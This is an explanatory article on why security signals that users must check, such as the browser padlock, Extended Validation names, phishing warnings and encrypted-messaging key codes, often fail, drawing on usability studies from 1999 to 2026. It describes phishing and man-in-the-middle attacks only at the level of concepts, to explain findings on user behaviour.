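# Why verification signals that people must check tend to fail

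## What is a verification signal, and what must a person do for it to work?

A verification signal is a sign that a computer system shows people so they can judge whether something is genuine or safe. Examples include the padlock beside a web address, a browser's full-page warning about a suspected fraudulent site, the short code that two users of a messaging app compare to rule out an eavesdropper, the label marking a picture as AI-generated, and the source links under a chatbot's answer.

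Suppose a bank customer opens the bank's website over a network that a thief controls. The thief's computer passes the pages along but changes links to the login page from "https", the prefix for an encrypted connection, to "http". The login page has its usual logo and layout, but the browser shows no padlock because the connection is not encrypted, and the thief can read whatever the customer types. In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007) staged this situation with customers of a real bank, and all 63 people whose behaviour they could verify entered their passwords.

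The padlock is a user-checked signal, which protects someone only if they notice it (or, here, notice that it has gone), understand it and act on it. With a machine-enforced check, software does the checking and acts on the result without needing a person's attention. Engineers have since built one for this very attack. *HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS)* (Hodges, Jackson and Barth, 2012) specifies a way for a website to declare that browsers may reach it only over secure connections. Once a browser has recorded this declaration, it uses only encrypted connections to the site, whatever prefix a link carries. If the connection has a fault, the browser drops it and offers no button for continuing. In a 2014 mailing-list thread about the standard, *Contradiction between sections 8.1 and 11.3 of RFC 6797?*, an engineer confirmed that the browser will not continue "under any circumstances".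 The check works only if the browser has already received the declaration, but this limitation does not depend on how alert the customer is.

The US standards agency NIST also distinguishes protections that depend on users staying alert from those that don't. Phishing means luring people to fake websites to collect their passwords, and NIST's draft definition of a phishing-resistant login requires protection "without reliance on the vigilance of the subscriber".

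Cranor (2008), in *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, tells designers to try automation first. Her example is antivirus software, which once asked the user what to do about every infected file and now usually repairs or isolates the file without asking. Some judgments still require a person's vigilance because they depend on context that the software lacks, which makes them hard to automate. For example, a user may know that a colleague would never send a particular attachment, and only the user knows which website they meant to visit.

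### What the browser checks and what it leaves over

HTTPS is the encrypted form of the protocol that carries web pages. Without it, someone else on the network can look at or alter a page before it arrives, as Google's Emily Schechter told site owners in *Moving towards a more secure web* (2016).

The browser and the website set up the encryption using a pair of keys, which are very long numbers. The site publishes one, the public key, and keeps the other, the private key, secret. In the simplest arrangement, anyone can scramble a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can unscramble it. The owner of a key pair can also sign a document by computing a digital signature from the document and the private key. Anyone with the public key can then check that the owner signed exactly that text, and the check fails if even a comma has changed.

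None of this shows whose public key the browser has received. A thief can quickly make a key pair and present the public key as the bank's. Websites therefore use certificates, which are signed statements that a cryptographic key belongs to a named website. *Why Phishing Works* (Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst, 2006) explains that organisations known as certificate authorities issue and sign these statements. Each browser carries a list of the authorities it accepts and warns the user when none of them has signed a certificate. Two people who have no such authority to rely on can compare key fingerprints, which are short codes derived from their keys.

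Software does nearly all of this checking, and does it well. The padlock then shows only that the connection is encrypted and that the site holds a certificate for the name in the address bar. That name may still be the wrong one. Dhamija and colleagues mention an address beginning "ebay-members-security", which some people would take for a part of eBay, and the owner of such an address can get a valid certificate for it. The security firm PhishLabs found certificates in use in 82.7% of phishing attacks in early 2021, as von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark report in *It builds trust with the customers*, their study of the padlock for Google. Hunt recalls in *The decreasing usefulness of positive visual security indicators* that "Look for the padlock" was once pretty solid advice. Few fraudulent sites had one at the time.

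### Five steps, any of which can fail

The most widely used account of how warnings fail comes from research on physical hazards such as solvents, machinery and medicines. The psychologist Michael Wogalter and his collaborators call it the communication-human information processing model, or C-HIP. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) presents a version in which a source sends a warning through a channel to a receiver. The warning must then get through the receiver's attention, comprehension, attitudes and beliefs, and motivation before any behaviour results. *A Communication--Human Information Processing (C--HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace* (Conzola and Wogalter, 2001) explains that processing can stop at any stage. A later version, summarised in *Preface to the Special Issue* (Mayhorn and Wogalter,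 2010), splits attention into switching to the warning and staying with it long enough to take it in. It also adds the influence of the surroundings, such as poor lighting or other text on the label.

Cranor adapted the model to computer security, and two of her additions matter here. The first is interference. An attacker may block a browser's warning or fake a padlock, whereas nobody is trying to remove the label from the solvent bottle. The second is capability. People may understand an instruction and agree with it but still be unable to follow it. Her example is password rules that require people to memorise many random-looking strings.

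For a user-checked signal, the two models together come down to five steps.

1. The system displays the sign. The software has to detect the condition, and no attacker or fault may keep the sign off the screen.
2. The person notices it, in competition with whatever the person came to do.
3. The person understands it, which includes knowing what to do next. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues quote an objection from 2002 that a padlock suggests a *place* made secure, when the thing protected is information in transit.
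4. The person believes it, and believes that the danger is worth an interruption. One participant in a study of phishing warnings saw a button for continuing anyway and "figured it couldn't be that bad".
5. The person acts on it in time, before the password has gone.

Losses multiply along such a chain. The figures in this table are invented, and each share is based only on the people who got through the previous step.

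| Step | Share who get through (invented) | People left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed | 100% | 1,000 |
| Noticed | 50% | 500 |
| Understood | 60% | 300 |
| Believed | 70% | 210 |
| Acted on in time | 80% | 168 |

Moderate failure rates at each step combine to leave only about 17% of people protected (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8). Even if each of the four human steps worked 90% of the time, about a third of people would drop out somewhere. With the original figures, clearer wording that raises understanding from 60% to 90% brings the total to 25%, while a design that makes everyone notice the sign brings it to 34%. Clearer wording alone cannot raise the total above 50% if half the people never see the sign.

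People do not always go through the steps in order, and Cranor warns against reading her framework as strictly linear. In *You've Been Warned*, the study with the "couldn't be that bad" participant, Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008) had sixty people buy small items from Amazon and eBay, then sent them fake emails about the orders with links to fraudulent copies of the two sites. Twenty of them saw the warning in the Firefox browser. All twenty left the site, although only thirteen had read the warning in full and only seventeen understood what it was about. In another group, two people closed the warning without reading it, then went back to the email and clicked the link again, repeating this four or five times before giving up. They thought the website was broken, and they never handed over a password.

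The multiplication holds for a sign that needs every step to succeed. Good design can let people skip some steps by making the careless response the safe one, which Egelman and colleagues call failing safely. A missing padlock does not fail safely, because the careless response is to type the password.

### Signs that interrupt and signs that do not

A passive indicator appears beside the task without interrupting it, while an interrupting warning stops the task until the person responds. Cranor treats the difference as a scale. An icon that only changes colour is near the passive end, sounds and animations are somewhere in the middle, and at the far end the person cannot continue without making a choice.

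Egelman and colleagues could compare passive and interrupting warnings directly because Internet Explorer 7 had both. Its more passive warning was a small box with no choices and no recommendation. The box could take up to five seconds to appear, and if the person had started typing by then, the keystrokes closed it. Six of the ten people in this group missed the warning at least once in this way, so its wording could not have helped them on those occasions. Nine of the ten gave their details to a fake site, the same number as in a comparison group of ten who got no warning. Nine of the twenty people given Internet Explorer's interrupting warning did so, compared with none of those given Firefox's. The groups were small, and people used the browser they already had, so the gap between the two interrupting warnings may partly reflect differences between the browsers' users.

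Warnings that interrupt users also change behaviour outside the laboratory. *Alice in Warningland*, a field study of more than 25 million browser warnings, found that users continued past only a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's.

Cranor points out that frequent interruptions about minor hazards, or about hazards that ordinary users can do nothing about, may teach people to ignore serious warnings too. She thinks a passive notice may be better in those cases, since experts can use it and everyone else can keep working.

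### Signs that reassure and signs that alarm

The padlock is a reassuring sign, which appears when things are in order, rather than an alarming sign, which appears when something is wrong. The attack on the bank customer works as well as it does largely because the padlock indicates danger only by its absence.

When a padlock is missing from a login page, nothing new appears on the screen to alert the customer. Wogalter and colleagues recommend large bold print, high contrast, colour, borders and flashing lights to get a warning noticed, but this advice only helps if there is a warning to display. A customer can detect a missing padlock only by remembering that it belongs there and looking for it at every login, unprompted. The customer must also interpret its absence as a sign of danger, which was not the natural conclusion when so many harmless pages lacked one. As late as 2016, Emily Schechter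 reported as a milestone that just over half of the pages loaded in desktop Chrome used HTTPS.

A reassuring sign is also easier for an attacker to get around than an alarm. The attacker has to suppress or avoid an alarm, but can leave out a reassuring sign or forge it. Dhamija and colleagues describe fraudulent pages that show a picture of a padlock in the page itself, where any web designer can put one. Some legitimate companies did the same on their login pages, which made the forgery harder to spot.

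Emily Schechter said Chrome was changing partly because users do not perceive the lack of a "secure" icon as a warning. From January 2017, the browser put the words "Not secure" beside unencrypted pages that asked for passwords or card numbers. TechRadar's *Google Chrome is now marking all HTTP sites as 'not secure'* reported the later extension of the label to every unencrypted page. Google introduced the label in stages because users also stop noticing warnings that appear too often. The bank customer on the thief's network would now have a warning to notice, but it would still be a passive one, a couple of words in the address bar. According to TechRadar, the label was meant mostly to press website developers into adopting HTTPS. If they did, browsing could become safer even if no visitor read the label.

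### Misses and false alarms

All of this assumes that the sign is right, but it can be wrong in two ways. A miss is a danger that goes by without a warning, and a false alarm is a warning when there is no danger. When a sign is meant to reassure, its presence on something dangerous is a miss, and its absence, if anyone notices it, works as a false alarm when the thing is harmless.

Designers can usually reduce missed attacks by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse. A phishing detector that flags every slightly odd address will miss few frauds but block many honest shops. The effect on the user depends on the base rate, which is the share of all the cases a person sees that are dangerous. When real attacks are rare, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms.

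False alarms undermine the fourth step, belief. Cranor notes that people who have seen a sign give false warnings may take it less seriously, and several participants in the phishing study admitted to this. One who ignored Internet Explorer's warning explained that it had been a false positive every time they had seen it before. Many had in fact seen a less serious warning about faulty certificates that looked much the same.

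The rate of false alarms also affects whether a person needs to be involved at all. Cranor writes that if a phishing detector is wrong rarely enough and the risk is significant, the browser should arguably block the site outright, with no override. Browser makers at the time believed they had to offer one, so the decision stayed with the user.

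## Did people look at the browser padlock?

In a 2005 eye-tracking study by Whalen and Inkpen, most participants looked at the padlock during ordinary online tasks, according to *Rethinking Connection Security Indicators* (Felt, Reeder and colleagues, 2016). But Schechter and colleagues note that many of the participants did not check whether a page was secure until the experimenters told them to behave securely, because the data at risk belonged to somebody else.

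But the padlock could protect a customer on the thief's network only if the customer noticed it was missing and then stopped, so glancing at it when it was there didn't help.

### What bank customers did as the signs disappeared

In their 2007 bank experiment, Schechter and colleagues tested whether people looked at the padlock, then tested two stronger signs. They recruited 67 customers of a single bank, most of them students, and put each one alone in a classroom with a laptop. The participants did dull tasks, such as logging in to look up their account balance and reporting whether the number of pennies was odd or even, which let them keep the balance private. A program on the laptop altered the bank's pages on their way to the browser, while the real connection to the bank stayed encrypted.

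At the first login, nothing was wrong. At the second, the padlock and the "https" were missing. At the third, the customer's site-authentication image was missing too. The customer chooses this picture when signing up, and the bank shows it above the password box at every login. A fraudulent copy of the site would not have the picture, so its absence should alert the customer. At the last login, a full-page warning copied from a test version of Internet Explorer 7 replaced the password page and advised the customer not to continue.

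The researchers also varied whose money seemed to be at stake. One group played a doctor doing some banking with a test account. Another played the same doctor, but their instructions included an extra paragraph about wanting to keep the password safe. The rest used their own accounts. The table gives the number who entered the password each time, out of those whose behaviour the researchers could confirm.

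| Group | HTTPS signs missing | Image missing too | Warning page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing a role | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 10 of 18 |
| Playing a security-minded role | 18 of 18 | 17 of 17 | 12 of 17 |
| Using their own account | 27 of 27 | 23 of 25 | 8 of 22 |
| Everyone | 63 of 63 | 58 of 60 | 30 of 57 |

None of the 27 customers in the first column stopped, but that is a small group. If one customer in ten would have stopped, the chance of finding none among 27 would be about 6%. The experiment therefore rules out a large vigilant minority but not a small one. Ignorance of the HTTPS signs doesn't explain the whole result, because three people mentioned them in a questionnaire afterwards, though only while explaining their reaction to something else.

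The image result is more surprising, because the bank had repeatedly told customers not to log in without their picture. The researchers had also turned away eleven customers who did not know about the feature or had never used it, so the remaining participants were the people most likely to notice its absence. The researchers replaced the picture with a notice (with "maintenance" misspelled) saying that the bank was upgrading its "award winning" feature. Of the 25 people using their own accounts, 23 logged in anyway. A real attacker could write the same notice, and reassuring signs in general have this weakness, because the attacker can make up an excuse for their absence.

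An attacker can sometimes show the correct image by passing the customer's username to the real bank and copying the image it returns. Banks nonetheless presented the image as proof that a site was real. Bank of America told customers that if they recognised it, they would "know for sure" they were in the right place. One participant clicked past the Internet Explorer warning, saw the correct image and typed the password, giving the image as the reason.

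The warning page was the only sign that stopped many people, and it stopped a larger share of those using their own accounts. Eight of those 22 people logged in despite the warning, compared with 22 of 35 role-players. The researchers excluded three more people from the own-account group because they said they had entered their passwords but the laptop's records showed no password. If all three did not log in, the share who went ahead falls from 36% to 32%.

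To compare the groups over the whole session, the researchers scored each person by how many signs of trouble they ignored before first refusing to log in. People using their own accounts scored lower, meaning safer, than the two role-playing groups combined (p = 0.037, so a gap this large would turn up by chance about 4% of the time if role-playing made no difference). The difference from the plain role-playing group alone was not statistically significant. This is modest evidence that role-playing makes people less careful. Most other experiments of the period used role-playing to avoid exposing real passwords, so they may exaggerate how readily people ignore a conspicuous warning. Role-playing doesn't explain why people ignored the missing padlock, since they did so equally with their own money and with a fictional doctor's.

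The study gives weaker evidence about how the signs compare with each other. The signs came in the same order for everyone, so by the time the warning page appeared, some people may have become suspicious or guessed what the study was about. Customers whose bank had trained them to look for a picture may also have paid less attention to the padlock than other people would.

### What people thought the padlock meant

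Felt and colleagues, who worked mostly at Google, used a browser extension to survey 1,329 Chrome users just after a page had loaded. Only 733 answered about the green lock, while the other 596 answered about the white page symbol that Chrome then showed on unencrypted sites.

Almost everyone connected the lock with security in some way. 40% described the connection, for instance as encrypted or private, 34% named a protocol such as HTTPS, and 36% mentioned security or safety in general (an answer could fall into more than one category). About 3% wrongly believed the lock meant that the site was honest. Far fewer people understood the white symbol. Only 21% said it meant that something was not secure, 9% mistook it for the site's own logo, and a handful thought it meant that the page was safe. The respondents were also unusually knowledgeable. Nine in ten were men, and many had heard of the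 survey through technology sites, so Felt and colleagues treat the results as an upper limit on what Chrome users in general understood.

Six years later, von Zezschwitz and colleagues reported an apparently opposite result. They showed 1,880 American Chrome users a picture of an unfamiliar online shop and, at the end, asked them to tick everything they thought the padlock meant. They judged that 89% had misconceptions.

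In the later survey, only 30% of respondents failed to tick that the connection was secure. Another 59% ticked it but also ticked something else, most often that "the website is secure", and the researchers counted them as overconfident. The remaining 11% ticked only the secure connection. Felt and colleagues would have scored many of the 59% as at least partly right, and people are more likely to give extra answers when they choose from a list of plausible options than when they fill in a blank box. The difference between the two surveys' results therefore reflects how strictly answers were marked more than what people knew. More worryingly, 51% of respondents thought a padlock meant it was safe to enter data, which is false on a phishing site and can cost them money.

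Google cited the 11% figure when it announced in May 2023 that Chrome would drop the lock. 9to5Google quoted the company attributing the figure to "our research in 2021". That research is almost certainly the survey that von Zezschwitz and colleagues published in 2022, because they all worked at Google and tested the replacement icon that Google later adopted. The two figures should therefore count as one result.

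### Would a missing padlock stop anyone?

The same survey contains the best evidence in the padlock's favour. Before asking what the icon meant, von Zezschwitz and colleagues asked people to rate the shop's trustworthiness and say whether they would probably continue with an order. Some people saw a padlock in the address bar, some saw a different icon and some saw no icon.

Most people didn't mention the padlock when asked to explain their rating. Of those who could see one, 44% referred to it. When it was missing or replaced, about a quarter pointed out its absence. But with no icon showing, only 17% of those who mentioned the missing padlock agreed that they would probably continue, compared with 61% of those who didn't. Overall, 74% expected to continue when the padlock was there and 50% when the space was empty.

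These answers overstate how well the padlock protected people. Multiplying the shares gives roughly 22% who both noticed that the padlock was missing and did not expect to carry on. At that rate, about six of the 27 bank customers using their own accounts should have withheld their passwords, but none did. If the true rate were 22%, a group of that size would produce no refusals about once in 800 tries.

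The most likely reason for the gap between the two studies is that von Zezschwitz and colleagues had just asked people to judge whether a site was trustworthy. They suspect that people seldom consciously make that judgment in ordinary browsing. Someone who believes in never buying from a site without a padlock may still not think of the padlock while looking up a bank balance. The studies also differ in other ways. An unknown shop deserves more suspicion than one's own bank, the studies were fifteen years apart, and the old Internet Explorer put its padlock in the bottom corner of the window. The survey also counted undecided people as not continuing.

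Many of the people who did apply the rule then changed their minds. The researchers showed everyone the panel that opens when a user clicks the icon, and the panel stated that the connection was secure. Among those who had noticed the empty space, the share expecting to continue rose from 17% to 78%, although the panel gave no information about whether the shop was honest.

### Putting the company's name in the address bar

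The certificate industry responded to the padlock's vagueness with the Extended Validation (EV) certificate. An ordinary certificate shows only that its holder controls a web address. Before granting an EV certificate, the issuer also checks that a particular legal entity controls the site, which takes days or weeks and carries a higher fee. Browsers then displayed that entity's name and country beside the address, or turned the address bar green. A PayPal customer would see "PayPal, Inc. [US]" on the real site but not on an imitation.

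*The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) tested the idea on people who didn't know they were in an experiment. For two weeks in January 2019, Chrome hid the company name from a random 1% of its users and kept it for another 1% as a comparison. Each group contributed data from millions of browsers. Anyone who relied on the name should have hesitated, left, or declined to fill in a form when it was missing from a site that had always shown it, since it would also be missing from a perfect forgery.

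| Behaviour on sites with EV certificates | Name shown | Name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Forms submitted, per page visit | 43.45% | 43.49% |
| Card suggestions accepted, when offered | 55.52% | 55.91% |
| Visits ended by closing the tab | 31.64% | 31.58% |
| Downloads started, per page visit | 3.77% | 3.44% |
| Site-information panel opened, per page visit | 0.25% | 0.02% |

Only the last row shows a real difference. People clicked on the name more often than on a bare padlock, possibly out of curiosity or by accident because it was a bigger target, but they did little with the panel that opened. For forms, the measurements rule out a change of more than about 0.4 percentage points in either direction. The null result therefore can't be explained by too small a sample, as it could be in a laboratory study of thirty people.

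Thompson and colleagues found one exception among twenty leading sites with EV certificates. People who could not see the name made fewer visits to that site, 14.3 per person against 18.6, and the difference remained significant after correction for the sixty comparisons they had run. They could not adjust for how much each person browsed in general, so the difference may be noise. Chrome also could not detect whether someone typed a throwaway password, and because every site was genuine, the experiment did not test how people respond to a missing name together with an odd-looking address.

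The researchers showed more than 1,200 people in the United States and Britain a login page for PayPal or HSBC and changed the country code beside the company's name. A Russian or Brazilian code made no measurable difference to how comfortable people felt about logging in, and at most 8% in any group mentioned it. Another 1,180 people saw a Google login page at an address that belonged to tinyurl.com. When asked to identify the site, 85% said Google. The researchers tried seven ways of displaying the address, most meant to draw attention to the part that identifies the site, and none made people significantly more wary.

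Certificate sellers defended EV on different grounds. Sectigo, the largest of them, sponsored research at the Georgia Institute of Technology and reported a 99% probability that a site with a company-branded address bar was legitimate. That can be true without contradicting the Chrome experiment, because an accurate sign doesn't protect people who don't notice when it's missing. The sign may even be accurate because people ignore it, since fraudsters have little reason to pay for an EV certificate if victims log in just as readily to sites without one.

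The badge also didn't always identify the right company. Thompson and colleagues describe a researcher who obtained an EV certificate for "Stripe, Inc.", a company he had registered in a different state from the well-known payments firm. Another researcher got one for a company called "Identity Verified". Accurate names could confuse people too. The budgeting site mint.com, for example, displayed the name of its owner, "Intuit Inc."

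### Fraudulent sites get padlocks, real and painted

The padlock became a less useful signal during the same period that researchers were finding people overlooked it. In 2013 only 14% of the top million websites used HTTPS, according to TechSpot. Certificates then became cheap and quick to obtain, for both honest and dishonest sites. By 2016 Felt and colleagues had given up on HTTPS as a defence against phishing. In 2019 the FBI warned the public not to trust a site just because it had a lock icon, according to iTnews Asia's *Chrome to drop lock icon showing HTTPS status*.

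A padlock is evidence of honesty only to the extent that honest pages have one more often than fraudulent pages do. Around 2021, at least 95% of the pages that most Chrome users loaded used HTTPS, and PhishLabs was finding certificates in about 83% of phishing attacks. Page loads and attacks are different units, so the comparison is loose, but on these figures a padlock was only about 1.15 times as likely on an honest page as on a fraudulent one. A missing padlock was more informative, because it was more than three times as likely on a fraudulent page (17% against 5%), but people didn't notice when the padlock was missing.

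The padlock could now harm people who did pay attention to it. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues cite a phishing experiment in which more people followed the links or entered passwords when the HTTPS signs were present.

Attackers could also forge the padlock. A web page controls everything inside its own area of the screen, so it can draw a picture of a browser window there, with an address bar and padlock. Jackson, Simon and colleagues (2007), in *An Evaluation of Extended Validation and Picture-in-Picture Phishing Attacks*, built a working imitation of Internet Explorer inside a web page. Its padlock opened fake certificate details when clicked, its fake phishing filter reported no problems, and the user could drag it around, though only within the edges of the real window. They then asked 27 people to sort twelve websites into real and fraudulent.

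The participants judged the fake windows legitimate 63% of the time. Matching the fake window's colour scheme to the rest of the computer's made no difference, and most people struggled to see a mismatch even when the researchers pointed it out afterwards. Only three people rejected all the fake windows. Two had tried a feature that the imitation lacked, such as right-clicking, and the other distrusted all pop-ups.

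EV's green address bar did not help people spot fake sites. Jackson and colleagues had one group read part of Internet Explorer's help file, which explained the green bar and the browser's phishing warnings. This made them more likely to accept both real and fake sites. Several concluded that every phishing page would trigger a warning, so a page without one must be safe. The study had only 27 participants, split into three groups, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

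An explicit warning did help. Some of the fraudulent sites had addresses that differed from the real one by a character or two, such as "paypa1" with a numeral in place of the last letter. People accepted these sites 48% of the time when the browser gave no warning, and 11% of the time when it displayed a yellow "suspicious page" notice. These people knew they were looking for fakes, so in ordinary use the notice would presumably be less effective and the fake windows would fool more people.

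### Chrome removes the padlock and starts asking first

In 2015, Felt and colleagues at Google tested forty candidate icons for Chrome. They kept the green lock, partly because users had already learned to look for one, which was also why Whalen and Inkpen had advised browser makers against replacing it. For unencrypted pages, the team chose a black circle with an exclamation mark, and Chrome later added the words "Not secure". By 2019, Thompson and colleagues at Google were recommending that browsers rely on warnings that interrupt people when something looks wrong, instead of passive signs that all is well.

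On 2 May 2023, the Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* announced that Chrome would replace the padlock. Google argued that HTTPS had become the norm and no longer needed highlighting, and that nearly all phishing sites displayed the lock as well. From version 117, Chrome instead showed a "tune" icon, a pair of sliders commonly used for settings, which doesn't imply that a site is trustworthy. In the survey by von Zezschwitz and colleagues, this icon had cut the share of people who expected to complete their order from 74% to 53%, though apparently no one expected this drop to carry over to real purchases.

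This left users relying on the passive "Not secure" label, which came too late. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026), in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, point out that the label appears only after the browser has made the unprotected connection, when an attacker may already have tampered with the page. Often the label never appears, because many old links load an unencrypted address for an instant and then forward the browser to an encrypted one. An attacker can hijack the connection in that instant without the user seeing any warning.

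Chrome now asks every user's permission by default before it makes an insecure connection to a public website, rather than relying on the user to check. Google announced the change on 21 October 2026. Chrome tries HTTPS first and asks only if that fails. *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports Google's claim that no other browser had done this by default for everyone.

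The change depended on making the warning rare. Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025) had announced the plan a year earlier in *HTTPS by default*. They put the HTTPS share of page loads in 2015 at 30–45%, when warning about every insecure page would have been intolerable. They thought that even at 95% or more, doing so would disturb most people regularly. Chrome therefore warns a user about a given site once, and again only if the user hasn't visited it for at least two weeks. It also exempts addresses on private networks, such as a home router's settings page, because they can't easily get certificates and only someone on the same network could attack them. Pogorelec reports that in the early rollout, nearly 95% of desktop users saw no such warning in a given week and fewer than 1% saw three or more.

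A bank customer on the thief's network would therefore see a full-page question before the login page loads, whereas in 2007 the only sign was a missing icon. If the bank has told the browser to insist on HTTPS, the browser refuses to connect and doesn't ask the customer. Otherwise the customer still decides, and can click "Continue to site".

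## Why did users of encrypted email and messaging rarely check keys?

Certificate authorities vouch for the keys of banks and shops, but few private individuals have anyone to do this for them. Two people who want to exchange encrypted messages must either check for themselves that they have each other's real keys or trust whoever supplied them. Since the late 1990s, researchers have tested whether people can check keys, first with email and then with messaging apps. Most participants failed unless someone had first explained why keys matter, and many never realised there was anything to check.

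### What PGP asks of its users

PGP (Pretty Good Privacy) is a program for encrypting and signing email. Classic PGP requires someone who wants to exchange secrets with a friend to complete six tasks.

1. Make a key pair, and back up the private key. Without it, nobody can ever open the messages encrypted for it.
2. Publish the public key, either by emailing it or by uploading it to a key server, a public database of names and keys.
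3. Get the friend's public key.
4. Confirm that this key really is the friend's, for instance by comparing key fingerprints over the phone.
5. Encrypt the message with the friend's public key and sign it with one's own private key.
6. Decrypt the reply with one's own private key, and check its signature with the friend's public key.

Skipping the key check causes no visible trouble, because messages still encrypt, arrive and open. But anyone can upload a key to a key server under any name. Suppose an attacker who can intercept Alice's email uploads a key labelled "Bob", and Alice uses it. The attacker decrypts her message with the matching private key, reads it, encrypts it again with Bob's real key and sends it on. If Bob also has a false key for Alice, the attacker can read and rewrite his replies, and forge signatures that both users' software accepts. Alice and Bob both see a properly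 encrypted conversation. Comparing fingerprints would expose this man-in-the-middle attack, because the fingerprint of the key Alice has for Bob would not match that of Bob's real key.

PGP helps somewhat with the fourth job. It lets users sign each other's keys to vouch for them, and it calculates a "validity" rating for each key from the signatures on it.

### Twelve people with ninety minutes each

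Whitten and Tygar (1999), in *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, tested PGP 5.0, which they chose because its interface was good by ordinary standards. They asked twelve experienced email users to play the coordinator of a political campaign and send the candidate's secret itinerary, signed and encrypted, to five colleagues. The participants had the manuals and could email the colleagues, played by a researcher, for help.

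Four of the twelve succeeded within 90 minutes, two of them only after fairly explicit hints. Three sent the secret unencrypted. Two of them realised their mistake at once, but the third seemed to believe that PGP had encrypted the message in the background. The most common mistake was encrypting with the wrong key. Seven people used only their own public key, so their colleagues couldn't open the messages.

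Few participants got as far as asking whether the keys were genuine. Of the eight who downloaded their colleagues' keys, three wondered aloud whether to trust the keys, and none used the validity ratings. One of the three was so worried about this that she made no further progress in her last ten minutes. Another noticed that the campaign manager's key had signed all five keys and took this as evidence that they were safe. That was the best reasoning anyone offered, but the manager's own key came from the same server. A forger could have uploaded a false manager's key and used it to sign four more false keys.

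Whitten and Tygar blamed the nature of security as well as the design of PGP. They argued mainly that security is usually a secondary goal. People want protection when they send an email, but they don't sit down to manage it, so they put off learning how it works and assume that it is working. The bank customers who typed their passwords when no padlock was displayed were also focused on another task.

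Whitten and Tygar list four other properties that make security hard to design for:

- Security depends on abstract rules that programmers find natural and most other people don't.
- Software can't easily give feedback on whether the settings are right, because only the user knows what they want to protect and from whom.
- Mistakes are hard to undo, since somebody may already have read a secret that was exposed for only a moment.
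- One weak point is enough for an attacker, so users have to attend to everything.

The last two mean that people can't safely learn security software by trying things out, as they would with a word processor. All three participants who leaked the itinerary did so while exploring the program.

Whitten and Tygar expected most users to trust every key they acquired, because these users feared eavesdroppers but not forgers. They recommended hiding the validity and trust ratings from beginners rather than making everyone check keys, but admitted that some security experts might find this alarming.

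### Later versions hid the encryption but left the keys

By 2006, PGP 9 could automatically encrypt outgoing email and decrypt incoming email. Sheng, Broderick and colleagues tested it on six novices in a pilot study, *Why Johnny Still Can't Encrypt*. All six could decrypt messages because the software did it for them, but none managed to verify a key or to encrypt or sign a message. To mark a key as verified, users had to sign it, but several clicked "verify" and expected that to be enough.

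The automation had also removed the feedback. Nothing on the screen showed whether PGP would encrypt an email while someone was writing it, or whether the email had gone out unencrypted. Sheng and colleagues also sent plain text made to look like a message that PGP had decrypted, the email equivalent of a fake padlock drawn inside a web page. Two of five people could not tell which emails were legitimate.

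*Why Johnny Still, Still Can't Encrypt* (Ruoti, Andersen and colleagues, 2015) tested Mailvelope, a browser extension that adds PGP to webmail. Ten pairs of students who were friends tried to exchange tax information from separate rooms, and nine pairs failed. The successful pair took the full 45 minutes, and one of its members had already studied public-key cryptography. Seven pairs, including the successful one, encrypted with the sender's own key, a mistake also seen in 1999. One participant emailed his private key and its password to his friend, which would let anyone who read that email decrypt his messages. Another said that in real life "I would have just given up and called".

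These failures could mean that encryption is too complicated for most people, or only that managing keys is too complicated. Sheng and colleagues cite the researcher Simson Garfinkel, who took the second view and blamed PGP's system for certifying keys more than its interface. The Brigham Young University group that tested Mailvelope produced good evidence for Garfinkel's view. In *Helping Johnny Understand and Avoid Mistakes*, Ruoti, Andersen and colleagues (2015) tested Pwm, a webmail tool that managed all the keys itself. In one version, a single click encrypted and sent the message. In the other, the user clicked "Encrypt", saw the scrambled text, and then clicked "Send".

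The two versions did about equally well. On a standard usability questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, the manual version averaged 81.1 and the automatic one 79.1. That difference is well within chance, and the study was large enough to rule out a true gap of more than ten points. The 51 participants sent sensitive information unencrypted in only 6 of 306 tasks, too few mistakes to detect a modest difference in safety between the versions. Mailvelope had scored 34.5 on the same questionnaire. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people can cope with encryption, whether or not they see it happen, once they no longer have to manage keys.

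Pwm also shows that automation doesn't have to leave people guessing the way PGP 9 did. Users of an earlier version had complained that it encrypted too quickly for them to believe it had done anything. The designers added short tutorials and an artificial delay of 1.5 seconds per recipient, with a message naming the recipient. None of these changes involved confirming whose key it was. Users had to trust the system that supplied the keys, and the experiment didn't include an attack on that system.

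### Messaging apps leave users one job

Signal and WhatsApp made the same trade-off for far more people. In April 2016, WhatsApp turned on end-to-end encryption, which lets only the people in a conversation read its messages, for more than a billion users. The app creates the user's keys, fetches the other person's key from the company's server, and encrypts and decrypts messages automatically. An attacker who controls the server, or a government that can compel its owner, could make it send a false key.

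Users only have to do the fourth job on the PGP list, checking each other's keys. Each app shows a 60-digit code, called a safety number in Signal and a security code in WhatsApp. Half of the code comes from each person's key. If both people see the same digits, or one phone successfully scans the other's QR code, nobody has swapped the keys.

Schröder, Huber and colleagues (2016), in *When SIGNAL hits the Fan*, attacked the Signal conversations of 28 computer science students in a Vienna laboratory. Partway through a chat with "Bob", the students' messages stopped going through, and they saw an error message about a change to Bob's identity key. In the instructions, the researchers asked the students to verify Bob and mentioned that they could call him into the room.

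Everyone noticed the error, but 21 of the 28 failed to compare keys correctly. Eight never found the page showing the keys, and that page did not explain what to do with them. Thirteen of those who failed believed they had succeeded. Six thought that accepting the new key counted as verifying it, and four were satisfied after meeting Bob or asking him questions. The seven who compared the keys correctly got a message that verification had failed, with no advice on what to do next. Only three of them suspected an attack, and three others blamed a fault in the app.

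Ordinary users would probably do worse, because these students knew about computers and were told to verify, so security was not a secondary goal for them. In a pilot that gave no hint about the feature, none of the six participants used it.

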